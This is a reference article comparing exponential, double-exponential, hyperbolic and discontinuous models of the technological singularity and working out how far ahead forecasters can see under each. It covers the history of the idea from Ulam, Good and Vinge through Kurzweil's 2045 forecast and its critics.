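# Exponential, hyperbolic and discontinuous models of the technological singularity

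## What the singularity and the predictive horizon mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point or period at which technological change becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that earlier ways of predicting fail. Most accounts tie it to artificial intelligence, on the reasoning that once machines can design better machines, human engineers no longer limit the pace of progress. People who expect a singularity disagree about the path to it. Some expect a steady exponential trend, some a curve that steepens towards infinity at a definite date, and others a jump that no one could have predicted from earlier trends. The predictive horizon is the furthest date about which a forecaster can still say something useful, and each path has different implications for it.

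### Where the idea came from

Theories of accelerating technology are older than the computer. According to the history *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology.

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological progress through a long memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, written by his friend Stanislaw Ulam after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject and did not give a date, describe a mechanism or mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential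 singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite, though Ulam may have used the phrase loosely.

Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument establishes that a feedback loop exists, but not how fast it runs. Each round of redesign might take longer than the one before, or yield less, and much of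 the later dispute over growth laws is about whether this would happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. In a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary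 progress, which without superhuman intelligence would produce more technology than anyone could properly absorb.

The same paper's most important image for forecasting is "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt this wall. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable in the near future. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reprints an earlier joke in which Vinge made the same point, saying that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

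### What people mean by the word

By 1998 the word had collected enough meanings to need sorting. Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea; thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found three separate claims under the one word:

- Verticality: technology will at some point advance so fast that its curve looks almost vertical.
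- Superintelligence: minds far beyond the human level will come into existence.
- Unpredictability: nobody on this side of the transition can know what lies on the other.

If the first two claims came true but the third, Unpredictability, failed, one could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom regarded that choice as a question about words, but he also objected to Unpredictability itself. Taken strictly, it means that knowledge of the aftermath is unattainable, not merely scarce. Nobody would then have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because nobody could tell which present actions would lead to one. Bostrom thought that forecasters could say a fair amount, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space and that the values its makers gave it would largely determine what it did there.

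Vinge replied that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He had meant to convey a "prediction horizon" as part of his idea, but never that anything would become infinite. He took his metaphor from physics and mathematics, where a singularity can mark the point at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, instead divided the field by argument into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

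| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI among them, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than human will make a future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could foresee what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
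| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent to superintelligence is rapid | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support one another. He does not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If change accelerates, smarter-than-human minds will arrive sooner than a linear projection would suggest. Those minds would make the future stranger, and because intelligence produces technology, they would also speed up change further.

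The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, because the forecaster would have to outguess a mind greater than his own. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress after the transition runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, so a curve fitted to the work of human engineers would be far too low. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also contradict each other, because anyone who expects a rapid ascent to minds vastly more powerful than ours is predicting something about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

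The case for absolute unpredictability rests on an analogy with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, will move next, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* generalizes this to say that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. But the argument applies to individual moves rather than outcomes, since a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still safely bet that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. It therefore supports a horizon past which forecasts lose detail, but not one past which prediction is impossible.

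Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings. Several refine the ones above. Others are quite different: a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve after which growth slows, and infinite progress in finite time, which in Sandberg's view few people, if any, find plausible. He saw three main groups among them: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. His entry for the prediction horizon names two possible causes, rapid change and the emergence of superhuman intelligence. Rapid change can shorten foresight gradually, on any curve that is steep enough, whereas superhuman intelligence would cut it off at a particular event.

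### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is too loose a word to separate the models. Take some measure of technology that stands at 1 today.

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage per year, so the doubling time never changes. If the measure starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 at years 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each decade adds more than the last, but the value is finite at every date.

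*Hyperbolic growth* has a doubling time that shrinks in proportion to the time left before a fixed date. Suppose that date is year 80. The measure reaches 2 at year 40, 4 at year 60, 8 at year 70, 16 at year 75 and 32 at year 77.5. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, and at year 80 the formula gives infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can follow the formula all the way. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two millennia of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the population was still finite a month before that date. Sandberg argues that a model may describe growth well for a long time and still fail near its end point, where forces it leaves out take over.

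One equation covers both laws:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is the level of technology or knowledge, g is a positive constant, and φ, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the present level speeds up further growth. Growth is exponential when φ = 1, and X goes to infinity at a finite date when φ is greater than 1. The hyperbolic series above has φ = 2 and g = 1/80.

*Discontinuous growth* has no equation of its own. A discontinuity, or jump, is a departure from the earlier trend that is too large to predict from that trend. The level may jump, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 500, 1,000, 2,000, where 500 appears instead of the expected 16 and doubling then resumes. The growth rate may also jump, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 80, 800, where the measure doubles at each step until it reaches 8 and then grows tenfold at each step.

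### Fast and discontinuous are different properties

Discussions of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, often conflate speed with discontinuity, and "hard takeoff" tends to suggest both. Speed is the amount of change per unit of time, while discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend. A quantity that has doubled every month for years grows 4,096-fold a year, yet anyone with last year's figures can work out next year's. An economy that has grown by 0.1 per cent a year for centuries and then switches to 3 per cent has departed sharply from its trend, but it still needs more than 23 years to double. Hyperbolic growth eventually exceeds any given speed without a discontinuity, because the same equation governs both its slow early stage and its fast later one.

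Very fast growth does not necessarily lead to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 analysis of self-improving AI, describes a process whose level rises from one generation to the next far faster than any exponential. The process never reaches a singularity because the total time its generations take grows without limit.

Observers' surprise is poor evidence that machine intelligence has jumped. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. If machines start at zero and gain two points a year, and everyone falls between 95 and 105, the machines stay below all humans for more than 47 years and then pass through the whole human range in five. Observers who notice differences only near their own level will report a sudden leap, although progress has not accelerated.

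A faster transition gives people less time to respond once it is under way, and if the transition is discontinuous, earlier data could not have warned them of it. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He also expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

### Does the horizon move?

People who build AI now often talk of horizons, though not always in Vinge's sense. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon". In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the lecture, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), he said that the early stages of the singularity were under way and told economists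 what to expect from it. Since he was making forecasts from inside the horizon, he must have meant a point of no return rather than a limit on prediction. On the day Clark published the lecture, the economist John Quiggin took the opposite view in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. His joke is about an arrival date that keeps slipping, which can happen for decades without changing how far ahead forecasters can see.

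The predictive horizon is the latest date about which a forecaster can say anything useful. If a forecaster in 2026 can say useful things about the world up to 2046 but nothing about later years, the horizon is 2046, twenty years away. If the horizon stays twenty years away, it will have moved to 2056 by 2036, and people will never reach it. If it instead converges on a fixed date, it may still be 2046 in 2036, only ten years away, and forecasters would then lose a year of foresight with each year that passes.

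The horizon may also be tied to an event, such as the first machine able to take over its own design, rather than to a fixed date. Delaying the event by five years would delay the horizon by five years, and a race between laboratories would bring it closer. Vinge leans towards this last view. He called humans "the initiators" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. But he did not believe that anyone could prevent it forever, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that if one country forbids it, someone else will get there first.

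## How far ahead one can see under each growth law

A small model makes it possible to compare the growth laws. It is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose that a forecaster can say useful things about the future until technology has grown to K times its present level, and nothing useful after that. K is the foresight factor. It stays constant here, although a forecaster's foresight might in fact improve along with technology. If X(t) is the level of technology at time t, the distance h to the predictive horizon is the number of years that satisfies

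X(t + h) = K · X(t)

The model assumes that forecasts fail once the world has changed too much, however many years that takes. The amount of change that is too much, K, depends on what the forecast is meant to do. *Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 mailing-list message, says that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor people in 1898 predict 1998. On this reading, Vinge worried about a worse failure, in which people cannot even imagine the possibilities. In the model, K is smaller for predicting the future than for imagining what is possible.

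### Steady exponential growth

If technology grows at a constant rate r, then X(t) = X(0)·e^(rt), and the condition above reduces to e^(rh) = K. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln K / r

The formula no longer contains the date, so the distance is the same in every year. If technology doubles every two years and K is 1,024, or ten doublings, the forecaster always sees 20 years ahead, and the horizon recedes by one year per year. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* calls the singularity on such a curve "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

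Because h depends on the logarithm of K, even large gains in foresight let a forecaster see only modestly further ahead. A forecaster with K = 32 sees ten years ahead. Multiplying K by 32, to 1,024, extends this to twenty years, and doubling K again adds just two more.

The same logarithm appears in a model by Hamacher that Sandberg describes, but there it comes from growing errors rather than growing technology. Supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in each round, and for some shapes of the two curves the outcome is chaotic, so small errors in the starting point grow exponentially. A forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds what the forecaster can tolerate. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays that moment by only a fixed number of rounds. Exponentially growing errors are therefore enough to keep the horizon at a constant distance,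 even if technology does not grow exponentially.

### Growth that speeds up

Under double exponential growth the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Call today's growth rate r, and let it grow at a constant rate a. Over the next h years the logarithm of X then rises by (r/a)(e^(ah) − 1). Setting this equal to ln K and solving for h gives

h = (1/a) · ln(1 + a · ln K / r)

As r rises, h shrinks. Suppose that technology is now growing at a rate that would double it every two years if the rate stayed constant, but that the rate itself doubles every ten years. With K = 1,024, the forecaster sees 12.5 years ahead today, 7.6 years a decade from now, 4.3 years after two decades and about a week after a century. h approaches zero but never reaches it, because r is finite at every date.

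Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call a growth explosion "Type I" when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. The economy can then accumulate the machines its output depends on, and each improvement in technology raises the rate at which they multiply.

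A finite-time singularity requires faster-than-exponential growth. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that first doubles in 34.65 years, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 69.3 years. A forecaster with K = 1,024 can foresee the first ten doublings, which take up all but about the last 25 days of that period.

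The general formula follows from the hyperbola X(t) = C/(T − t), where T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity and C is a constant. The condition for the horizon becomes C/(T − t − h) = K·C/(T − t), and therefore

h = (T − t)(1 − 1/K)

For a given K, the forecaster always sees the same fraction of the time remaining before T. If T is 80 years away and K is 1,024, the horizon lies about four weeks short of T. Forty years later it lies about two weeks short, so it has moved forward by only two weeks. With K = 2, the forecaster sees half the remaining time, which is 40 years at first and 20 years four decades later. A larger K moves the horizon closer to T but never past it.

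On a hyperbola, a forecaster can see most of the remaining time and still see hardly any of the remaining growth. For the forecaster with K = 1,024, only the last four weeks are out of sight, but all growth beyond 1,024 times today's level of technology happens in those weeks.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that eventually goes to zero, and that ordinary super-exponential growth does not produce one. The doubling times must also have a finite sum, as they do in the population example. Suppose instead that successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, which is roughly the pattern of a double exponential. A thousand doublings then take about seven and a half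 years, a million take more than fourteen, and the total time grows without limit.

One rule covers all the smooth curves. Differentiating X(t + h) = K·X(t) shows that the horizon date moves forward each year by

(growth rate today) / (growth rate at the horizon)

years. On an exponential the two rates are equal and the horizon moves one year per year. On the hyperbola above, growth at the horizon is K times as fast as today, so the horizon moves only 1/K of a year. On any curve slower than exponential, growth at the horizon is slower than today's, and the forecaster's view lengthens with time.

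Today's growth rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead one can see. When all three curves start at a rate that would double technology in two years if it stayed constant, and K is still 1,024, the exponential gives a view of 20 years. The double exponential, whose growth rate doubles every decade, gives 12.5 years, and the hyperbola gives 2.9. Two forecasters who agree on the current growth rate can differ sevenfold on how far ahead anyone can see, because they disagree about how that rate will change.

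A real process might also pass from one law to another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a path on which AI capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as machines shorten each round of improvement, then grows exponentially again, but much faster, once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off. Under the K-fold model, the distance one can see ahead is constant during the first exponential phase, shrinks during the acceleration, and stays constant at a shorter length during the second exponential phase. If capability doubles ten times as quickly in the second phase as in the first, a 20-year view becomes a two-year view. When capability levels off and can no longer grow K-fold, the model sets no limit on how far ahead one can see.

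### Does the answer depend on the measure?

How far ahead one can see depends on the choice of measure, which matters more for some results than for others. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the rating scale that chess players use. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same progress is exponential on that scale. A forecaster who can see until strength has grown K-fold therefore has a horizon at a constant distance, while one who can see until the Elo rating has grown K-fold has a horizon that moves further away every year.

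The date of a finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure than the constant distance to the horizon under exponential growth does. If a quantity goes to infinity at T, so does its logarithm, and the horizon converges on T whichever of the two the forecaster uses. The exceptions are pairs of measures where only one can become infinite. For example, the average time a machine runs between failures may go to infinity on the day its reliability reaches 100 per cent, but a perfectly reliable machine does not prevent prediction. The constant distance under exponential growth holds only if K multiplies the quantity that grows exponentially.

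### A jump

A jump adds a different kind of limit. Suppose the forecaster knows the jump's date, τ, but not what will follow. The trend up to τ is then no guide to what comes after, so the horizon is either τ or the ordinary limit t + h, whichever comes first. Suppose, for example, that growth is exponential, with the usual 20-year view, and the jump comes in 2056. Until 2036 the jump makes no difference, because the forecaster could not have seen as far as 2056 anyway. From then on the horizon stays at 2056, and the view shortens by a year every year until the jump. Afterwards the view lengthens again, by an amount that depends on the kind of jump. A forecaster who also knew the size of the jump could extend the forecast across it.

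Usually nobody knows τ. Suppose that each year, if the jump has not yet happened, it has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The expected wait is then 1/0.05 = 20 years. If no jump has happened by 2036, the expected wait is still 20 years, because the years already spent waiting don't change the chance of a jump in the next year. A forecaster who in 2026 gave 2046 as the expected date must now give 2056, even though the actual date of the jump is fixed and is now ten years closer.

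If an event has the same chance of happening every year, a forecaster should push its expected date back by exactly one year for each year that passes without it. From outside, this looks like failure, and Quiggin's joke about fusion power makes fun of it. The slipping date does count against anyone who claimed to know a fixed date, but it cannot show that the event will never happen.

Forecasters seldom know the yearly chance of a jump either, so they revise their estimate of it as years pass without one. Suppose someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 1 per cent a year. The expected wait is the average of 20 and 100 years, which is 60. After 20 years without a jump, the probability that the lower figure is correct has risen to about 70 per cent, and the expected wait has grown to about 76 years. The expected date is now about 36 years later than first forecast. If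 the yearly chance rises over time, perhaps because more laboratories are working on the problem, the expected date can instead get closer.

The expected wait doesn't show how far ahead one can predict, because the jump may come much earlier. If the chance of a jump is 5 per cent a year, the old trend has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting another 20 years. A forecaster who wants at least even odds that the trend still holds can look 13.5 years ahead, and one who wants 90 per cent confidence can look only two. These distances stay the same as the years pass, as they do under exponential growth, so the forecaster's horizon can keep receding right up to the year of the jump.

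### What moves the horizon

The growth equation from the previous section, dX/dt = gX^φ, shows what sets the date T and whether anyone can change it. Putting everything that contains X on one side and adding up the growth from the starting level X0 gives, for any φ other than 1,

(X0^(1−φ) − X^(1−φ)) / (φ − 1) = g · t

When φ is greater than 1, the term X^(1−φ) shrinks to nothing as X grows without limit. The time needed to reach infinity is therefore

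T = X0^(1−φ) / ((φ − 1)g)

With X0 = 1, φ = 2 and g = 0.05, T is 20 years away. Halving g makes it 40 years, while doubling X0 and keeping g at 0.05 makes it 10. Aghion and colleagues derive the same result for g = 1, though their φ is the amount by which the exponent exceeds one. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* calls such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the starting level.

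The date is also very sensitive to φ. With X0 still 1 and g still 0.05, so that technology starts out growing at 5 per cent a year, an exponent of 2 puts T 20 years away, 1.5 puts it 40 years away and 1.1 puts it 200 years away. An exponent of exactly 1 gives no such date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three fields of AI research to get an exponent of 1.39 for a world in which AI does all the work of AI research. At that exponent, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the nine doublings in the paper's calculation take about 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. Extending the calculation indefinitely puts T about 19 months from the start, and a forecaster with K = 1,024 could see to within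 six weeks of it. Chan and colleagues do not expect growth to become infinite, because some problems can only be solved in sequence and hardware has a top speed. For two of the three fields, the range of uncertainty also includes values at which progress would slow down.

T is a fixed date only as long as g stays the same. Halving g doubles the time that remains, so the earlier it is done, the more it delays T. In the 20-year example, halving g at the outset delays T by 20 years, but halving it in year 10 delays T by ten years, and in year 19 by only one. A five-year pause with no growth at all delays T by five years whenever it happens, though towards the end there is less time to arrange it.

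Exponential growth has no singularity date T to postpone, so slower growth only lets one see further ahead. Halving the growth rate r in the original example extends that horizon from 20 years to 40, whenever the halving occurs. Under a jump, the date depends on whoever triggers it, and a project that is the only one able to do so can delay it by waiting. If many projects could each trigger it, restraint by one of them only lowers the yearly chance of a jump. Cutting that chance from 5 to 2.5 per cent doubles the expected wait from 20 years to 40.

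Some of the policies that Chan and colleagues propose would affect these quantities. They suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, tools to verify agreements on the pace of progress, and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Such limits could change the growth law as well as delay a date. If capability may at most double each year, growth can be no faster than exponential, and a forecaster with K = 1,024 can see at least ten years ahead for as long as the limit holds. Under hyperbolic growth, that distance would shrink over time. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow down every company except a favoured one.

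People who expect a smooth trend do not always accept that anyone can change it. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension" to the idea of influencing the singularity. According to the post, Kurzweil thought a model was weaker if it allowed individuals to speed up the singularity, because the singularity would then seem to require them to act. This is an opponent's report of private conversations and may be unfair. In any case, the mathematics does not favour the view attributed to Kurzweil. The growth rate r, like g, summarises what researchers, investors and governments do. If a curve has been smooth for fifty years, that is evidence that their efforts have been steady, but not that they could not have acted differently.

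### Relative and absolute horizons

So far the horizon has been relative: it lies K times above wherever technology stands today, and so it moves when technology does. Many people mean something else by a singularity, namely a particular level of technology such as human-level AI. That makes the horizon absolute. If L is the level in question, the time left on an exponential is

ln(L / X(t)) / r

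and this falls by one year every year. Let L be 1,024 times the level of 2026, with a doubling time of two years. In 2026 the relative and the absolute horizon are both 20 years away. In 2036 the relative one is still 20 years away, the absolute one is ten, and in 2046 technology arrives at L. An exponential has no special point of its own, but anyone can mark a point on it, and the curve will get there on schedule.

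Lorrey (1998), in the mailing-list message *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, maintained that the singularity is the horizon of a person's vision, always in the future and never reached. Another participant, den Otter, objected in a reply that Legg (1998) quoted the same day that if the word means the emergence of superintelligence, it refers to a real event at a fixed point in time, perhaps 30 years away. Both were right under their own definitions, since Lorrey described a relative horizon and den Otter an absolute one. A single exponential curve can have both.

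AI research offers a measured example of an absolute level. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the "time horizon"; here it is called the task horizon to distinguish it from the predictive horizon. According to METR (2026), it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires a little over seven doublings, or just over four years. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which would reduce this to less than two years. By extending that trend, they expect models to complete tasks that take humans several months by mid-2028.

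Such a forecast needs only a steady exponential and a chosen level, not a finite-time singularity or a jump. It does not establish whether reaching that level would limit foresight. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR warns that a model with a given task horizon cannot necessarily do every intellectual task of that length. Reaching month-long tasks would be a milestone on a familiar trend, but it would be a predictive horizon only if something about machines at that level, such as the ability to take over their own design, made the years after it harder to foresee than the years before.

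The table lists the cases side by side. In the rows for jumps and for absolute levels, technology otherwise grows exponentially.

| Case | Distance from today | As the years pass | Effect of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln K / r | Stays constant; the horizon recedes one year per year | Halving r doubles the distance |
| Double exponential | (1/a) · ln(1 + a · ln K / r) | Shrinks towards zero but reaches it at no date | Halving r lengthens the distance, but does not double it |
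| Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | (T − t)(1 − 1/K) | Shrinks to zero at T | Halving g doubles the time left until T |
| Jump at a known date τ | τ − t or ln K / r, whichever is smaller | Stays constant at first, then shrinks to zero at τ | Delaying the trigger delays τ by the same amount |
| Jump with a constant 5% yearly chance | Expected wait of 20 years | The expected date recedes; the event does not | Halving the chance doubles the expected wait |
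| Absolute level L | ln(L / X) / r | Shrinks by one year per year, to zero when technology reaches L | Halving r doubles the time left |

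## Exponential growth and the objection that it has no special point

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known attempt to date the singularity from a smooth trend. He extends the growth of computing power to a level he expects the world to reach in 2045. The main objection is that an exponential curve looks the same at every date, so nothing on the curve itself could mark a singularity.

### The law of accelerating returns

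Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described technology as an evolutionary process with two feedback loops. In the first, each stage supplies the tools for building the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. In the second, a technology that gets cheaper attracts more money, which speeds up its improvement. The first loop alone gives exponential growth, and the second makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially.

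Kurzweil accepts that any single method of computing follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He holds that a new method then takes over and keeps the trend going. By his count this had happened four times, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. His evidence is the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines built over the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth would put them on a straight line, but they lie on a curve that bends upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

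Sandberg sets out the mathematics in two steps. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to V:

V = c1·W and dW/dt = c2·V

Together these give dW/dt = c1·c2·W, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. The second step adds the resources that people spend on computing, which grow exponentially at a rate a. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power times resources. If r is the growth rate at the start,

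dW/dt = r·e^(at)·W

and the solution is

W(t) = W(0)·exp((r/a)(e^(at) − 1))

This is the double exponential of the previous section. Sandberg writes the solution as exp(Ct²), which does not satisfy the equation. Its growth rate, 2Ct, rises linearly, but the equation requires a rate that rises exponentially. The error seems to come from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, which also has t² in the exponent, and it becomes large over long periods. If the growth rate doubles between year 10 and year 20, then by year 80 it is 8 times its year-10 value under Sandberg's formula and 128 times under the correct one. Kurzweil gave the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

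Sandberg also asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate, independent of technology. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing. If resources rose in proportion to W, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's appendix derives the same result, but he rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect the equation to fail near that date, but it doesn't explain why growing knowledge wouldn't affect spending on computing.

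His other reason is that the data fit a double exponential. The appendix gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth rate on this curve doubles about every 57 years. The formula implies that the doubling time should have fallen from about 14 months in 2005, when the book came out, to 11 months in 2023, for a total gain of about 220,000-fold. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the actual gain at about 11,200-fold and the doubling time at about 16 months. By his figures, computing kept growing exponentially after 2005, but the growth rate did not keep rising.

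### From a smooth curve to 2045

Since an exponential never reaches infinity, Kurzweil has to choose a level and calculate when technology will get there. "I set the date for the Singularity", wrote Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, at 2045, because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

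1. All human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, which is 10^16 for each of ten billion brains.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware therefore matches all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. A trillion dollars then buys 10^35, a billion times the human total.

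Kurzweil places the singularity at the third step because he thinks the second does not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts grants that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, but objects that Kurzweil gives no reason why the events of the early 2030s would not transform society.

The choice matters because going from 10^17 to 10^26 is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Under the formula in Kurzweil's appendix, this takes about 23 years and ends in 2049. At a constant sixteen months per doubling, it takes 40 years. Kurzweil nevertheless kept the 2045 date in his 2024 book and wrote that the world was on schedule.

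Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power affect the date less. According to the appendix, a simulation detailed enough to capture every connection between neurons might need 10^19 calculations per second rather than 10^16. At one doubling a year, this thousandfold increase would delay Kurzweil's date by only about a decade. But the date also assumes that the software will be ready in time, and AI Impacts notes that he never converts progress in software into years.

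### Where is the knee of the curve?

Kurzweil often describes the singularity by the shape of the growth curve rather than by a level it reaches. In 2001 he called it "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". In 2005 he wrote that growth turns explosive beyond "the knee of the curve", and in 2024 that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

The blogger amitp (2005) pointed out that exponential curves do not have knees. On a chart with ordinary axes, an exponential looks flat for most of its length and then seems to turn upwards near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If people see the knee where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it always lies 3.3 doublings before the end. If technology doubles every two years, the knee appears in 1979 on a chart that ends in 1986, and in 2019 on one that ends in 2026.

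Kevin Kelly used this observation to argue against the singularity in his 2006 essay on The Technium. If the singularity is the place where the curve looks vertical, every generation with exponential growth will see one just ahead. Kelly illustrates this with drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, progress looks vertical 30 years from now. When Winston extends the same curve by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical now looks almost flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line on which no point stands out.

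### Drum's extended chart

Kelly's second argument concerns a chart in Kurzweil's book called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events in evolution and technology on logarithmic axes, with years before the present on one axis and years until the next event on the other. The events fall close to a straight line, which stops about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum, a writer sympathetic to Kurzweil, extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should by then be about a week apart. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

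This is because the gap between events along such a line is a roughly fixed fraction of their distance from the present. In Drum's examples, events ten thousand years ago were several thousand years apart, and events a century ago were a few decades apart. By the same pattern, events a month ago would be about a week apart, and the gap shrinks to nothing today because the chart-maker set today as zero.

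Kelly overstates his case when he writes that any chart of this kind will show a singularity at the present. If the events had come at regular intervals, the line would be flat. He also mistakes the sloping line for exponential growth, but a straight line on this chart describes a hyperbola. Kurzweil says that the rate of major innovations doubles every decade. If that had been true for the past thousand years, the rate would have risen 2^100-fold, and innovations in the year 1000 would have been further apart than the age of the universe.

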